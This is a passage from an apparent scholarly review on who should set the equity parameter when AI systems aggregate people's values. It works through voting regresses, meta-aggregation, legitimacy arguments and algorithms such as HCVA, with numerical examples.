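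An ordinary majority vote does give an answer. The people at 1, 2, 2 and 3 are closer to the consensus at p = 1 than to that at p = ∞, so p = 1 wins by 4 to 1. It beats p = 2 by only 3 to 2, because the person at 3 is closer to 3.6 than to 2. The preferences here do have the structure that Abramowitz and Mattei expect. The three people with the lowest answers prefer p = 1, the person at 3 prefers a p of about 1.65, and the person at 10 prefers p = ∞. Each of them likes a setting less as its consensus moves further from their own answer.

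The regress stops only because majority voting already favours one side. With an odd number of people and a single question, the consensus at p = 1 is the median answer, and no other position can beat the median in a majority vote. A self-interested majority will therefore never choose a setting that gives a different consensus. Majority voting is in effect a utilitarian setting, so it is not a neutral way to choose between utilitarian and egalitarian settings, and the person at 10 could fairly object that the group settled the question by deciding to vote.

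The group might try to avoid this by asking for principle preferences instead, but the person at 10 gains by professing egalitarianism, whether or not they believe in it. If the group adopts p = ∞ rather than p = 1, that person's gap falls from 8 points to 4.5. The others each gain between 1.5 and 3.5 points if the group adopts p = 1 instead, so they have a reason to profess utilitarianism. Nobody can tell from the answers who is sincere. The clearest evidence of sincerity would be somebody asking for a setting that hurts them, such as a person at 2 asking for p = ∞.

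### Naming a setting on principle

Now suppose that people do answer sincerely and name the setting they believe is right. They use a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for fully utilitarian and 1 for fully egalitarian, and they name 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. To combine these numbers, take a simple rule that slides in a straight line from the median to the midpoint of the extremes. With a setting of t, it returns

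(1 − t) × median + t × midpoint

The median of the five named settings is 0.2 and the midpoint is 0.5, so the rule returns 0.2 + 0.3t. A utilitarian rule (t = 0) would choose 0.2 and an egalitarian rule (t = 1) would choose 0.5, so neither chooses itself. The only rule that chooses itself is the one where t = 0.2 + 0.3t, which gives t = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The group would also reach that setting by following the regress upwards. Starting at 0, it gets 0.2, then 0.26, then 0.278. Starting at 1, it gets 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.305. Each step leaves 30% of the previous distance to that setting. The median and the midpoint are never more than half a unit apart on this scale, so this percentage can never exceed 50%, and the method always leads to exactly one setting.

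Someone still had to choose the scale, even though this looks like a solution to the regress. It looks like one because the group has found a setting consistent with its own members' views without anyone imposing a starting point.

Suppose the organisers square all the numbers, so that someone who would have written 0.3 now writes 0.09 and means the same rule. The named settings become 0, 0, 0.04, 0.09 and 1, with a median of 0.04 and a midpoint that is still 0.5. The rule labelled t on the old scale is labelled t² on the new one, and it now returns 0.04 + 0.46t. This equals t² when t is about 0.53. The chosen setting has moved from the utilitarian half of the original scale to the egalitarian half, even though nobody has changed their mind.

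The p in the distance formula runs from 1 to infinity, so it has to be compressed to fit a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula doesn't determine which compression is correct. Both 1 − 1/p and 1 − 1/p² put p = 1 at 0 and p = ∞ at 1 and keep the settings in the same order, but the first puts p = 2 at 0.5 and the second puts it at 0.75.

A group could avoid the problem by taking the median of the named settings, because the median depends only on their order. On either scale, the group would get the rule that people originally called 0.2. But taking the median means using the utilitarian end of the rule to choose the setting, and egalitarians in the group would have reason to object.

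Exaggeration also remains a problem. If the person who named 1 actually preferred 0.3, an honest answer would have given a result of about 0.19 on the original scale instead of 0.29. Anyone who designs a system to combine principle preferences, as Trevorrow and Ajmeri do, has to deal with both the scale and the incentive to exaggerate.

### Choosing the outcome that most procedures support

Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005), suggests skipping the choice of a procedure. Each person submits a vote and the procedure they judge to be right. The group then applies each submitted procedure to the votes and adopts the outcome that comes up most often.

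Dietrich illustrates this with 30 people electing one of four candidates. Fourteen think plurality is the right procedure, eight favour the Borda rule, and eight favour the Hare system, which eliminates candidates one at a time. Candidate 1 wins under plurality, and candidate 2 wins under both Borda and Hare. If the group first voted on the procedure, plurality would win with 14 votes, and candidate 1 would be elected. Dietrich's rule elects candidate 2, because 16 people favour procedures that elect that candidate. If more than half the group agree on one procedure, his rule always gives that procedure's outcome.

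The rule depends on what Dietrich calls Procedural Autonomy, the premise that the group's own judgements about procedure should determine how it combines its members' views. A group that wants a monarchy would get one, whatever the experts recommend. When Dietrich calls a decision "legitimate", he means only that it respects this premise, so people who reject the premise might have no reason to accept the decision.

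He discusses several arguments for the premise without committing himself to any of them. One is that people may refuse to take part in a procedure they think is wrong, or ignore its results. Another is that choosing a procedure involves moral commitments, which outsiders shouldn't impose. A third is that decisions ought to follow the will of the people, which arguably includes their views on how to decide. Members may also know things about their group and its problem that no general theory takes into account. All of these arguments could support letting residents, rather than a software company, decide how far an energy policy should favour the most distant resident.

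Dietrich also gives reasons for doubt. People may know too little about procedures to judge them well, and some may favour undemocratic ones. People may also not want to form a view independent of their own interests. Even if they do, they may hide it unless it helps their favourite option win, and Dietrich admits that this makes his rule highly manipulable. The practical argument isn't decisive either, since many societies function with procedures their members don't strongly support.

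To counter manipulation, he proposes collecting people's judgements about procedure before they know what the group will be deciding, then reusing those judgements for all decisions of the same type. This should help when people can't predict whom a procedure will favour. It would help less with p if the same people are always in the minority, because a resident whose values differ from everybody else's can predict that an egalitarian setting will be useful to her, even if she doesn't know the next question.

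The rule also does not account for how a group reaches an outcome. Dietrich acknowledges that democrats might object to a benevolent dictator who always does what the majority wants, although the outcomes would be the same as under majority rule. Someone who thinks that residents should choose p may likewise object to a company choosing it, even if the company picks the number the residents would have chosen.

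Dietrich proves that his rule is the only one that meets three conditions: it doesn't depend on who submitted which procedure, it responds to every change in support, and it treats the outcomes as bare labels. The third condition is reasonable only under what he calls the "unknown distance" assumption, which says that the rule shouldn't presuppose which outcomes are close to each other. This assumption is appropriate in an election, because a fair voting rule shouldn't presuppose that two candidates are politically similar.

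Dietrich gives an example where the assumption fails. Three people have to decide whether to build two houses, one house or none, and their preferred procedures lead to three different answers. His rule produces a tie, but one house is the best compromise because it lies between the other two options. He says the assumption also fails when the outcomes are rankings, since two rankings can be very similar or very different.

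Value systems are in the same position. The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues measures the distances between them, so a group that uses it can't claim the distances are unknown. Suppose two of the five people think p = 1 is right, and the other three choose p = 2, p = 3 and p = ∞. Their settings produce consensuses of 2, 2, 3.6, 4.6 and 5.5. Dietrich's rule picks 2 because it comes up twice, although three of the five people think the consensus should be at least 3.6. If all five had chosen different settings, each result would have come up once, and the rule would have produced a five-way tie.

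The group could instead look for a compromise between the five consensuses, but it would again need a value of p for the distance formula, so the regress returns in a milder form. If each person applies the principle they named before to these five results, as Abramowitz and Mattei would expect, the new results range only from 3.54 to 3.75. Another round narrows the range to between 3.6 and 3.65. The five people still disagree about p, but their disagreement matters less each round because the results are closer together. This method also avoids placing the settings of p on a scale, although it depends on the scale used for the original answers.

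It doesn't remove the reward for exaggerating. Suppose the person whose own answer is 10 named p = ∞ but privately believes in p = 2. If they had named p = 2, the group would have reached a consensus of about 3.3 instead of 3.6.

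## Arguments about who has the right to set it

Each way of ending the regress starts with something somebody has already chosen, such as a list of rules, a scale or a group of voters. No theorem can establish who was entitled to choose it. Disputes about this often mix the questions of which setting is morally correct, who may decide on a setting, and what makes the decision legitimate to people who dislike it.

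Whether a value of p is morally correct, whether someone is free to choose it, and whether others should accept that choice are separate questions. Suppose a software company sets p = 2 in a tool for town councils. Even if p = 2 is morally correct and the company is free to design its product as it likes, a resident could still ask why she should go along with a number the company picked for her. A council may have the right to set p and still choose badly, but most people think they should put up with at least some bad decisions from a body that has the right to make them.

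### The case for a fair process

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues for working on the last two questions without waiting for an answer to the first. In his view, every major Western moral theory either has implications that seem clearly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't count on persuading others, because reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel warns could lead to domination. He therefore calls the problem political and looks for a fair way to choose principles despite that disagreement.

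One candidate principle he lists is the interest of everyone, weighted in favour of the worst-off. That is a welfare rule with ε above 0, so his question about who may choose the principle also applies to the equity parameter. He considers three fair ways of choosing, and some help more than others with setting the parameter.

The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which could rule out a policy that leaves someone without food, however much everyone else gains. But the rights with the widest support mostly prohibit actions, so they can't determine the value of p. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed on what those principles mean. The citizens' forum in Súdwest-Fryslân similarly endorsed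 a fair distribution without specifying what counts as fair.

The second is Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel tentatively expects them to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose from it. Suppose they must choose between the earlier policies A (utilities of 9, 9 and 1) and B (5 each). Someone who judges a gamble by its average result chooses A, which averages 6.33, while someone who judges it by its worst result chooses B. The veil removes self-interest, but it turns a disagreement about equality into one about risk, and ε then measures how cautious the chooser is.

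The third is voting and public discussion. Gabriel thinks this can add legitimacy to an already defensible principle by showing that people have actively endorsed it. He admits that choosing a voting process raises "the prospect of regress", but answers that no perfect system exists and that designing a voting system is an art. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which imperfect system a council should use.

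### Why designers can't stay out of it

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid these problems by building a system that follows society's views, because society has no single aggregate view. Somebody must first decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The equity parameter belongs to aggregation, but the other two decisions can matter just as much.

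Baum's main example is a self-driving car that can save either time or energy. He cites a study in which the car's programming changed its energy use per mile by 13%. If the car learns from its occupants, everyone else who lives with the pollution has no say. People's values are also hard to measure. An environmentalist may drive fast while believing that people should drive slowly, so the car would learn to speed if it watched her drive but to save energy if it asked for her views. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6% (future gains are worth more than present ones) to infinity (future gains are worth nothing).

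Designers can't leave these decisions to the system, since it needs them before it can start. Baum compares this to the problem of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Seth Baum concludes that designers can't avoid ethics by deferring to society. The argument that people should have a say in what affects them still holds, but less strongly, because designers still impose some of their own views. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, and add that aggregating people's judgements moves the moral choices elsewhere, often into a learned model where they are hard to see.

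Seth Baum's argument is convincing about a system's first setting, but it doesn't follow that designers are entitled to choose that setting or that it has to last. Men gave women the vote, yet hardly anyone today would base women's right to vote on the authority of an all-male electorate.

### Three ways to treat the disagreement

Which process is fair depends on the kind of disagreement it has to settle. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, starts with two easy cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their beliefs are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because people can reasonably treat it either way, or ignore the disagreement and apply a moral theory. Robinson calls the three approaches epistemic, compromise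 and moral solutions.

They can lead to different policies. Suppose three of five people think ε should be 0, the other two think it should be infinite, and the choice is again between A (9, 9 and 1) and B (5 each).

- A designer who is sure that the worst-off should come first sets ε at infinity and chooses B, whatever the five people think. This is a moral solution.
- A majority vote on the setting picks ε = 0 and therefore A. This is a compromise solution.
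- An epistemic solution could treat the five opinions as evidence and give ε = 0 a 60% chance of being correct. Weighting each score by its probability gives A 0.6 × 6.33 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.2 and gives B 5, so B wins.

The last calculation assumes that a point of utilitarian value is worth the same as a point of egalitarian value, which is open to dispute.

Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest, because they either ignore the disagreement or depend on agreement that may not exist. She finds that neither of the other two kinds is better in general. People can also disagree about which kind of solution to use and how to settle that disagreement, so a designer has to start somewhere. She proposes starting where the moral risk is lowest, taking into account both the chance of a moral mistake and how serious it would be.

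This is good advice for one designer with a settled view of the downsides. It is less helpful to a divided group, because the moral views that divide its members also shape their estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks inequality hardly matters, for example, will see little danger in ε = 0.

### Designers and regulators

Designers know the most about what a setting does. Few residents, for example, could have warned a council that p = 1 would leave the Dutch table of links empty. Since designers can't give up control completely, it may also be more honest to hold them responsible for the number than to pretend that the public chose it.

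Designers are experts on what a setting does, but not on whether its effects are worth having. Someone who can calculate how far a setting shrinks the largest gap and widens the average one is no better placed than a resident to say whether that trade-off is fair. No one asked designers to decide for the public, either. Baum cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and notes that the field is mostly male. Designers may also favor their customers. A car company sells to the people inside the car, so it has a reason to value their time above the quality of other people's air.

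Regulators in a democracy have a mandate. Voters can remove the government that appointed them, and courts can often review what they do. A regulator can also hold competing companies to the same rule, so that no company loses customers by protecting a minority. Gabriel argues that people avoid having values imposed on them if AI systems follow principles of justice that their own society endorses. Critics in the United States already apply the criminal justice system's standards of fairness to software that recommends parole.

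However, AI systems often affect people outside a regulator's jurisdiction. The car in Baum's example adds to global warming in countries whose voters had no part in regulating it. Gabriel also denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, since some oppressive practices have wide local support.

After an election, a new minister with a slightly different view of ε can reverse the choice between A and B, although nothing else has changed. Voters may have wanted that, but people make plans around rules, and Robinson discusses the view that consistent, predictable decisions have value even when people disagree about the rule.

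### Stakeholder votes and meta-aggregation

A vote can supply the consent of the people who have to live with the result, which expertise and official position can't, and it gives those who lose the same say as everyone else. Gabriel mentions arguments that majority voting counts everyone equally, lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and may produce better decisions.

Before anyone can vote, though, somebody has to decide who the voters are, and that decision can change the outcome even if the same setting wins. Among the five people, p = 1 beats p = ∞ by 4 to 1 when each votes for the nearer consensus. If six neighbours who share the outlier's answer of 10 join the group, the 11 people choose p = 1 by 7 to 4 under the same voting rule, but the p = 1 consensus is now 10 instead of 2. The first group's outlier, who had reason to oppose p = 1, now has reason to support it.

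Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that future generations can't vote. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he warns that people could bias the result by changing society itself, in extreme cases through fertility policy or genocide. He thinks a society needs ethics to tell good influence from bad, and governance to act on the difference. A vote alone can't provide these safeguards, because the influence may already have shaped the voters.

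Majorities may also favour themselves, as they do in the 4-to-1 vote. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that a system can reflect majority values while seriously burdening minorities.

A correct overall total can hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A council that used such a model to estimate what residents want could forecast the town's overall preference correctly while misrepresenting both groups.

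Meta-aggregation gives the losing side a different kind of reason to accept the decision. Charlie, the utilitarian who has a long walk to the metro, can see that the city decided by a principle he believes in. This is also the appeal of Dietrich's Procedural Autonomy, the idea that a group's own views about procedure should determine how it decides. But it works only for people whose principle prevails, which excludes an egalitarian who lives near Charlie and has the same long walk.

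Meta-aggregation still requires somebody to decide whose preferences about principles count, how to ask for them, and how to turn them into one setting. These are Baum's three decisions applied to the choice of principle, where residents are less likely to notice them. If the designer makes all three, the designer keeps much of the power that meta-aggregation was meant to remove.

### Whether the regress defeats all four

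A sceptic might argue that it doesn't matter who sets the parameter, because every setting is illegitimate. On this view, a choice is legitimate only if the chooser followed a legitimate rule, and that rule is legitimate only if somebody chose it legitimately. Legitimacy would therefore require an endless chain of earlier choices, and no real chain goes back forever.

But the same reasoning would make every law illegitimate, along with any decision not to use AI. Robinson makes a similar point about a proposed ban on relying on disputed moral claims. People can also dispute the method of deciding, so either nobody could obey the ban or no decision would be legitimate, which she doesn't find believable. A town can't avoid the issue by declining to choose a value of p, because a distance formula can't run without one and the software will use its default.

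The regress also affects the four candidates unequally. A regulator relies on a constitution that citizens already use for other purposes and can amend. A vote needs an electorate and a voting rule, and most towns have both. Meta-aggregation needs an electorate too, plus a formula and a scale that most residents have never heard of. A designer who picks a number needs no procedure, but has no answer when asked why they should be the one to choose.

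In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) starts the regress from the demand that designers avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree. She argues that the existing ways of stopping it are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy for designers. Her objection has force against anyone who wants a starting point that isn't arbitrary at all, but arbitrariness comes in degrees. A town that lets its ordinary electorate vote on p makes a less arbitrary choice than one that lets only car owners vote.

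The regress does rule out claims to neutrality. A company can't truthfully say that its system reflects only the public's values if the company chose how to combine them.

### Accountability instead of a neutral start

Legitimacy could depend on what people can do about a rule now, rather than on the rule's history, as the sceptic assumes. On this view, a setting is legitimate if some identifiable person or body has to justify it, the people it affects can challenge it and get an answer, and a successful challenge changes it. The chain of rules can then start from an arbitrary choice, or even an unjust one like an all-male electorate, because later decisions can correct it.

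Gabriel thinks it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to current morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be making similar mistakes. By this reasoning, the equity parameter should remain open to correction even if people chose it unanimously.

Suppose a council adopts p = 2 for two years, publishes what the consensus would have been at p = 1 and p = ∞, and has to answer residents who object. A resident who thinks p should be ∞ can accept p = 2 for now because she can see what she loses under it and has a real chance of changing it. She doesn't have to agree that 2 is correct or that the council chose it by a perfect rule.

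Allowing the setting to be revised is the best answer to the regress, but revision also takes a rule, so someone must decide how many objections are enough. The regress therefore returns, although a mistake that lasts two years does less harm than a permanent one. Some mistakes also do lasting harm before the next revision. For example, changing p later won't restore a landscape that the town has already covered with wind turbines.

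Permanent minorities are a harder problem. A cyclist in a city of drivers may be free to object every year but always lose. Accountability to the majority does not help her, because the majority can still outvote her. She needs somebody who can overrule it, such as a court, and that again raises the question of who gave the court its power.

People also can't challenge an equity parameter they don't know about. If Baum and Slavkovik are right that aggregation often hides moral choices inside learned models, people will be unable to challenge the setting in many systems, whoever chose it.

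### If a correct setting exists

A moral realist might object to the whole discussion, because if inequality is bad to some definite degree, voting for p = 1 doesn't make p = 1 right. Robinson assumes that there are moral facts, and notes that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a popular vote may produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics.

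Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems shouldn't follow aggregated preferences, because human values often produce corrupt or failing societies. They add that negotiating standards among everyone affected wouldn't help if the parties held harmful values, since the procedure could endorse those values. They propose instead that a system should aim at competence, within fixed limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

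But their floor doesn't determine p. They leave legitimate trade-offs between values to people, such as whether to judge educational advice by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. The choice between a consensus of 2 and one of 3.6 looks like the same kind of trade-off. So someone who accepts their argument still needs a person or body to set p.

A full realist could go further and claim that one value of p or ε is correct. That would answer the first question but not the other two. Each of the five people might be certain that a different value is correct, and the one who was right would have no way to prove it. Gabriel rejects building a single moral theory into AI for this reason, which holds whether or not the theory is true.

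There may also be no single correct value of ε, even if there are moral facts. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, and argues that AI can't help with such choices in the way people might hope. Policies A and B could be an example. If they were exactly equal, raising everyone's utility under A by 0.1 would make A better. Someone who still can't say which is better after that improvement has some reason to think they are on a par. In that case morality might rule out very high and very low values of ε and allow many in between. Within that range, who has the right to choose would matter more than who has the best moral judgement.

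### The same regress in one person's mind

Many people who believe there is a correct setting aren't sure what it is, so they face a regress of their own. Someone torn between ε = 0 and ε = ∞ needs a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, but she may be unsure of that rule too, and of the rule for choosing between such rules.

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that this regress can still lead to a definite answer. Suppose she thinks ε = 0 and ε = ∞ are equally likely to be correct, so policy A is worth either 6.33 or 1. She is also unsure how to combine the two values. One rule averages them, and a more cautious rule takes the point halfway between the average and the lower value. She gives each rule a 50% chance of being right. At every later level, she applies the same two rules to the two results from the level before, again giving each rule a 50% chance.

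| Level | Value of A by the averaging rule | Value of A by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| Limit | 2.78 | 2.78 |

Suppose the alternative to A is a policy that gives everyone 3. At the first level, the averaging rule favours A and the cautious rule favours the alternative. In the limit, both rules favour the alternative, so she knows to choose it without learning which rule is right.

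Trammell proves that the values converge under certain conditions. The person must consider a finite number of rules, each of which gives an answer in every case and responds smoothly to small changes. Whenever the values differ, each rule must return a value strictly between the highest and lowest. The person must also hold the same views about the rules at every level and measure all the values on one numerical scale.

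Requiring a rule to return something in between excludes some familiar rules. Suppose she is 99% sure of the averaging rule but gives a 1% chance, at every level, to a rule that takes the lowest value, as ε = ∞ does. The value of A then falls towards 1, and A loses to a policy that gives everyone 1.01. If she also gives some chance to a rule that takes the highest value, the range never shrinks. Trammell doesn't feel able to dismiss such extreme rules completely, and someone choosing an equity parameter can't either, since the lowest-value rule is the egalitarian end of the parameter's range.

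Trammell's proposal also assumes one person's probabilities. A group would first have to decide whose probabilities to use and how to combine them, so the questions of standing and aggregation return. A regulator who followed the method perfectly could reach a well-reasoned value of ε and still have to explain to the public why it was based on the regulator's doubts rather than theirs.

### Criteria for judging a choice

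These arguments suggest five things to check when a particular person, body or procedure sets the parameter.

| Criterion | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Did the people who live with the result authorise the chooser, either directly or through a body that answers to them? |
| Competence | Does the chooser know what each setting does, and to whom? |
| Independence from self-interest | Does the chooser gain more from one setting than from another? |
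| Openness to challenge | Can people find out what the number is, object to it and get a reasoned answer? |
| Ease of revision | Can somebody change the number before it does lasting harm? |

The criteria can conflict. The people with the most at stake have the strongest claim to a say, but they also have the most to gain from a biased setting. Easy revision helps a resident who has just lost a vote, but it also lets a new majority remove a minority's protection. Changing the number every month would also undermine stability, which Gabriel counts among the marks of a good process.

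Adding up weighted scores for each candidate wouldn't resolve these conflicts, because people would dispute the weights too. But some comparisons don't need weights. Suppose a council and a company would get the same expert advice and neither would profit from the result. If only the council has to publish the equity parameter, answer for it at an election and change it when residents win the argument, the council has the better claim to set it.

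## Algorithms that compute the setting from people's views or past decisions

Many systems collect people's values without collecting their views on how to combine them. For example, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) presents a way to learn how much weight each stakeholder gives to different features of an outcome. The method then rescales everyone's weights to a common length and averages them, which amounts to maximising total utility. The designers have therefore already set the equity parameter at its utilitarian end. Other algorithms try to compute the setting from people's views about principles or from officials' past decisions.

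### From principle preferences to a value of p

Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation (HCVA), which first aggregates people's preferences among principles to set p, then uses that p to aggregate their values.

1. Each person states how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice, an egalitarian in the paper's example, answers 0.9.
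2. The distance formula combines these answers at p = 1.0, then at 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until one more step changes the result by less than 0.005.
3. The method averages all the results and picks the p whose own result is closest to that average.
4. It uses this p to combine people's preferences between values and, separately, their judgements of actions.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri respond to the regress by averaging over many values of p, because any single value would favour one way of combining people's views about p.

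Taken literally, though, the third step picks the p with the most typical result, whether that result leans towards equality or away from it. If everyone in a group answers 0.9, every p returns 0.9, the search stops after 1.0 and 1.1, and a group of convinced egalitarians gets an almost purely utilitarian setting. If the members of a divided group all reverse their answers, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.7, all the results reverse too, but the same p still gives the result closest to the average.

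The paper describes no other step that would link egalitarian answers to a high p. If the software follows the description, p depends on how people's answers are spread out, not on which principle they favour. A direct link would need a scale for converting answers into values of p. The choice of scale would be arbitrary, as it is when a group states its settings outright.

### The test on European survey data

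Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating each of 23 countries as one person. They used questions about the importance of following traditions and of having a good time as proxies for two values, traditionalism and hedonism. The action to judge was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. To measure principle preferences, they used responses to the statement that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. In the five countries whose figures they print, agreement among those who took a side ranged from 57% (Czechia) to 88% (Austria).

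HCVA set p to 2.5. The researchers compared HCVA with four other methods, including the transition point, which gave p = 2.2. The transition point is the p whose consensus lies halfway between the two extremes. Each country then ranked the five consensuses by how close they were to its own value system.

| Method | p | First places | Borda points | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |
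| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several values of p at once | – | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |

HCVA won both votes narrowly, although the transition point had a smaller median distance. The two consensuses are nearly the same. The preference for tradition over hedonism is 0.36 under HCVA and 0.35 under the transition point, and their judgements of the benefit scheme agree to two decimal places. On a scale from −1 to 1, support for the scheme was between −0.02 and 0 under all five methods, so the choice of method hardly affected the decision.

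The distances in the table probably exaggerate the differences. The egalitarian consensus and the one from several values of p also agree to two decimal places, yet one median distance is more than eight times the other. This is probably because the researchers normalised the distances in a way that magnifies small gaps.

Country averages hide disagreements among citizens, so Trevorrow and Ajmeri repeated the test with individual respondents. HCVA came first for 23,004 of about 40,000 people, and the transition point came first for 11,119. Grouping people by country therefore doesn't explain HCVA's win.

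The result was less robust to changes in the principle preferences. The researchers tested eight invented sets of preferences with the countries' real values, and the transition point won in seven. When every country leaned utilitarian, it won by 15 first places to 4. HCVA won only when each country's principle strongly favoured its own values. In two sets where the principles favoured those values less strongly, HCVA lost by 12 to 6 and by 15 to 4.

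All these scores measure how close a consensus is to people's values. Trevorrow and Ajmeri left principle preferences out of the scoring because HCVA would otherwise have won automatically, but the test therefore penalises HCVA for doing what it is designed to do. Charlie, the utilitarian with the long walk to the metro, would count as badly served even if he accepts the decision. Nobody asked the respondents whether they would regard a setting as legitimate, and the scores can't show this.

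The question about living standards is only a rough guide to people's views on aggregation, because someone can want small differences in income and still believe that the majority should decide where to build a metro station. The researchers also assume that people answer honestly, as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, though they acknowledge that members of a minority could gain by exaggerating how egalitarian they are.

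### What the designers still choose

HCVA's designers choose settings for the algorithm that selects p, rather than choosing p themselves. Trevorrow and Ajmeri say they set the stopping threshold of 0.005 "arbitrarily" and found that it gave good results. They concede that the method is not completely unbiased, since a larger threshold would end the search sooner and lower the chosen p.

The average also depends on how the trial values of p are spaced. Equal steps in p put as many trials between 2 and 3 as between 1 and 2. Equal steps in 1/p would put half of all possible trials between 1 and 2, giving the utilitarian end more influence over the average.

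Averaging the results is itself a choice of equity setting, because the distance formula returns the mean at p = 2. The designers have in effect ended the regress at p = 2, whereas taking the median would have ended it at p = 1. A resident who asks why the town uses 2.5 can learn that it came from her neighbours' answers, but she would also need to ask about the threshold, the grid and the mean.

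### Combining several values of p

A group could use several values of p at once instead of picking one. Salas-Molina and colleagues add the distance formulas for each value and look for the consensus that minimises the total.

Simply adding the two formulas doesn't work, because they produce numbers of very different sizes. In the researchers' example, a forest-planning exercise in Lycksele, Sweden, seven people who used the forest for recreation compared five criteria. The lowest possible score was about 184 at p = 1, which adds up every gap, and 4 at p = ∞, which counts only the largest. Adding the formulas gave the same consensus as p = 1 alone, so the egalitarian principle had no effect. The researchers therefore divide each formula by the lowest score it can reach on its own, so that both contribute about equally.

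| Principle | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 6 |
| p = ∞ | 3.03 | 4 |
| Both, rescaled | 1.13 | 4 |

The mixture protects the most distant person as well as p = ∞ does and leaves the group as a whole only slightly worse off. It also shows that the reported p = ∞ consensus was poor. As in the European data, many answers tied at p = ∞, and the software returned one with a needlessly large average gap. Anyone who favours p = ∞ would benefit from adding a small utilitarian term to break ties.

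For the five people who answered 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, the rescaled mixture of p = 1 and p = ∞ gives a consensus of 3. This mixture gives the two principles equal weight, however many people hold each one. Salas-Molina and colleagues also suggest that each principle could be weighted by its number of supporters. If four of the five people backed p = 1 and one backed p = ∞, weighting the rescaled formulas by 4 and 1 would give 2, the purely utilitarian result. With the numbers reversed, it would give 5.5, the purely egalitarian result. Somebody therefore has to decide which principles to include and whether to give equal weight to each principle or to each supporter.

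### The transition point as a default

A town could calculate the transition point from people's values and use it automatically, without asking about their principles, so nobody would gain from misstating those principles. Its strong results with the invented preferences suggest that it often stays close to what people value, but they are less impressive because the method computes p from the same values that the test uses for scoring.

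The default also does not depend on what people think about fairness. If nine in ten residents rejected utilitarianism, the transition point would still be halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results. Giving the two principles equal standing is a moral choice, and those residents could reasonably ask who made it.

The halfway default also leaves people with an incentive to exaggerate their values. If the person at 10 in the five-person example answered 100 instead, the egalitarian consensus would rise from 5.5 to 50.5 and the halfway consensus from 3.75 to 26.25. A town that used this default would need to limit the answers people can give, and those limits would partly determine the result.

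### Several agreements instead of one

The algorithm in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* divides people into groups that each reach their own consensus. Everyone starts with their own value system. In each round, they move towards people whose values are within their tolerance, while their original values pull them back. Links break between people whose values are too far apart, and the process continues until each connected group has settled on one value system.

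Suppose the five people all have a tolerance of 3, and their utility falls at the same rate with distance from their own answers. The people at 1, 2, 2 and 3 would form a group with a consensus of 2, and the person at 10 would stay alone. Every value of p gives the four a consensus of 2, so they have no reason to disagree about p. The remaining dispute over p is between the group and the fifth person, and the method doesn't address it.

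In general, each group maximises the sum of its members' utilities, so the designers have also fixed the equity parameter within the groups. The paper leaves other principles to future work.

At the strictest tolerance, many of the Dutch groups had only one member. These people get a perfect utility score because they haven't compromised with anyone, but they may have no influence on what the town does. Higher average utility is therefore weak evidence of a fairer outcome.

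Separate agreements are more useful when a single one would be meaningless. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) discusses people who associate security with gun control and others who associate it with owning a gun. An average of the two might describe a view that nobody holds. The paper suggests either grouping similar interpretations first or treating "public security" and "personal security" as different values.

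### A shortlist for every setting

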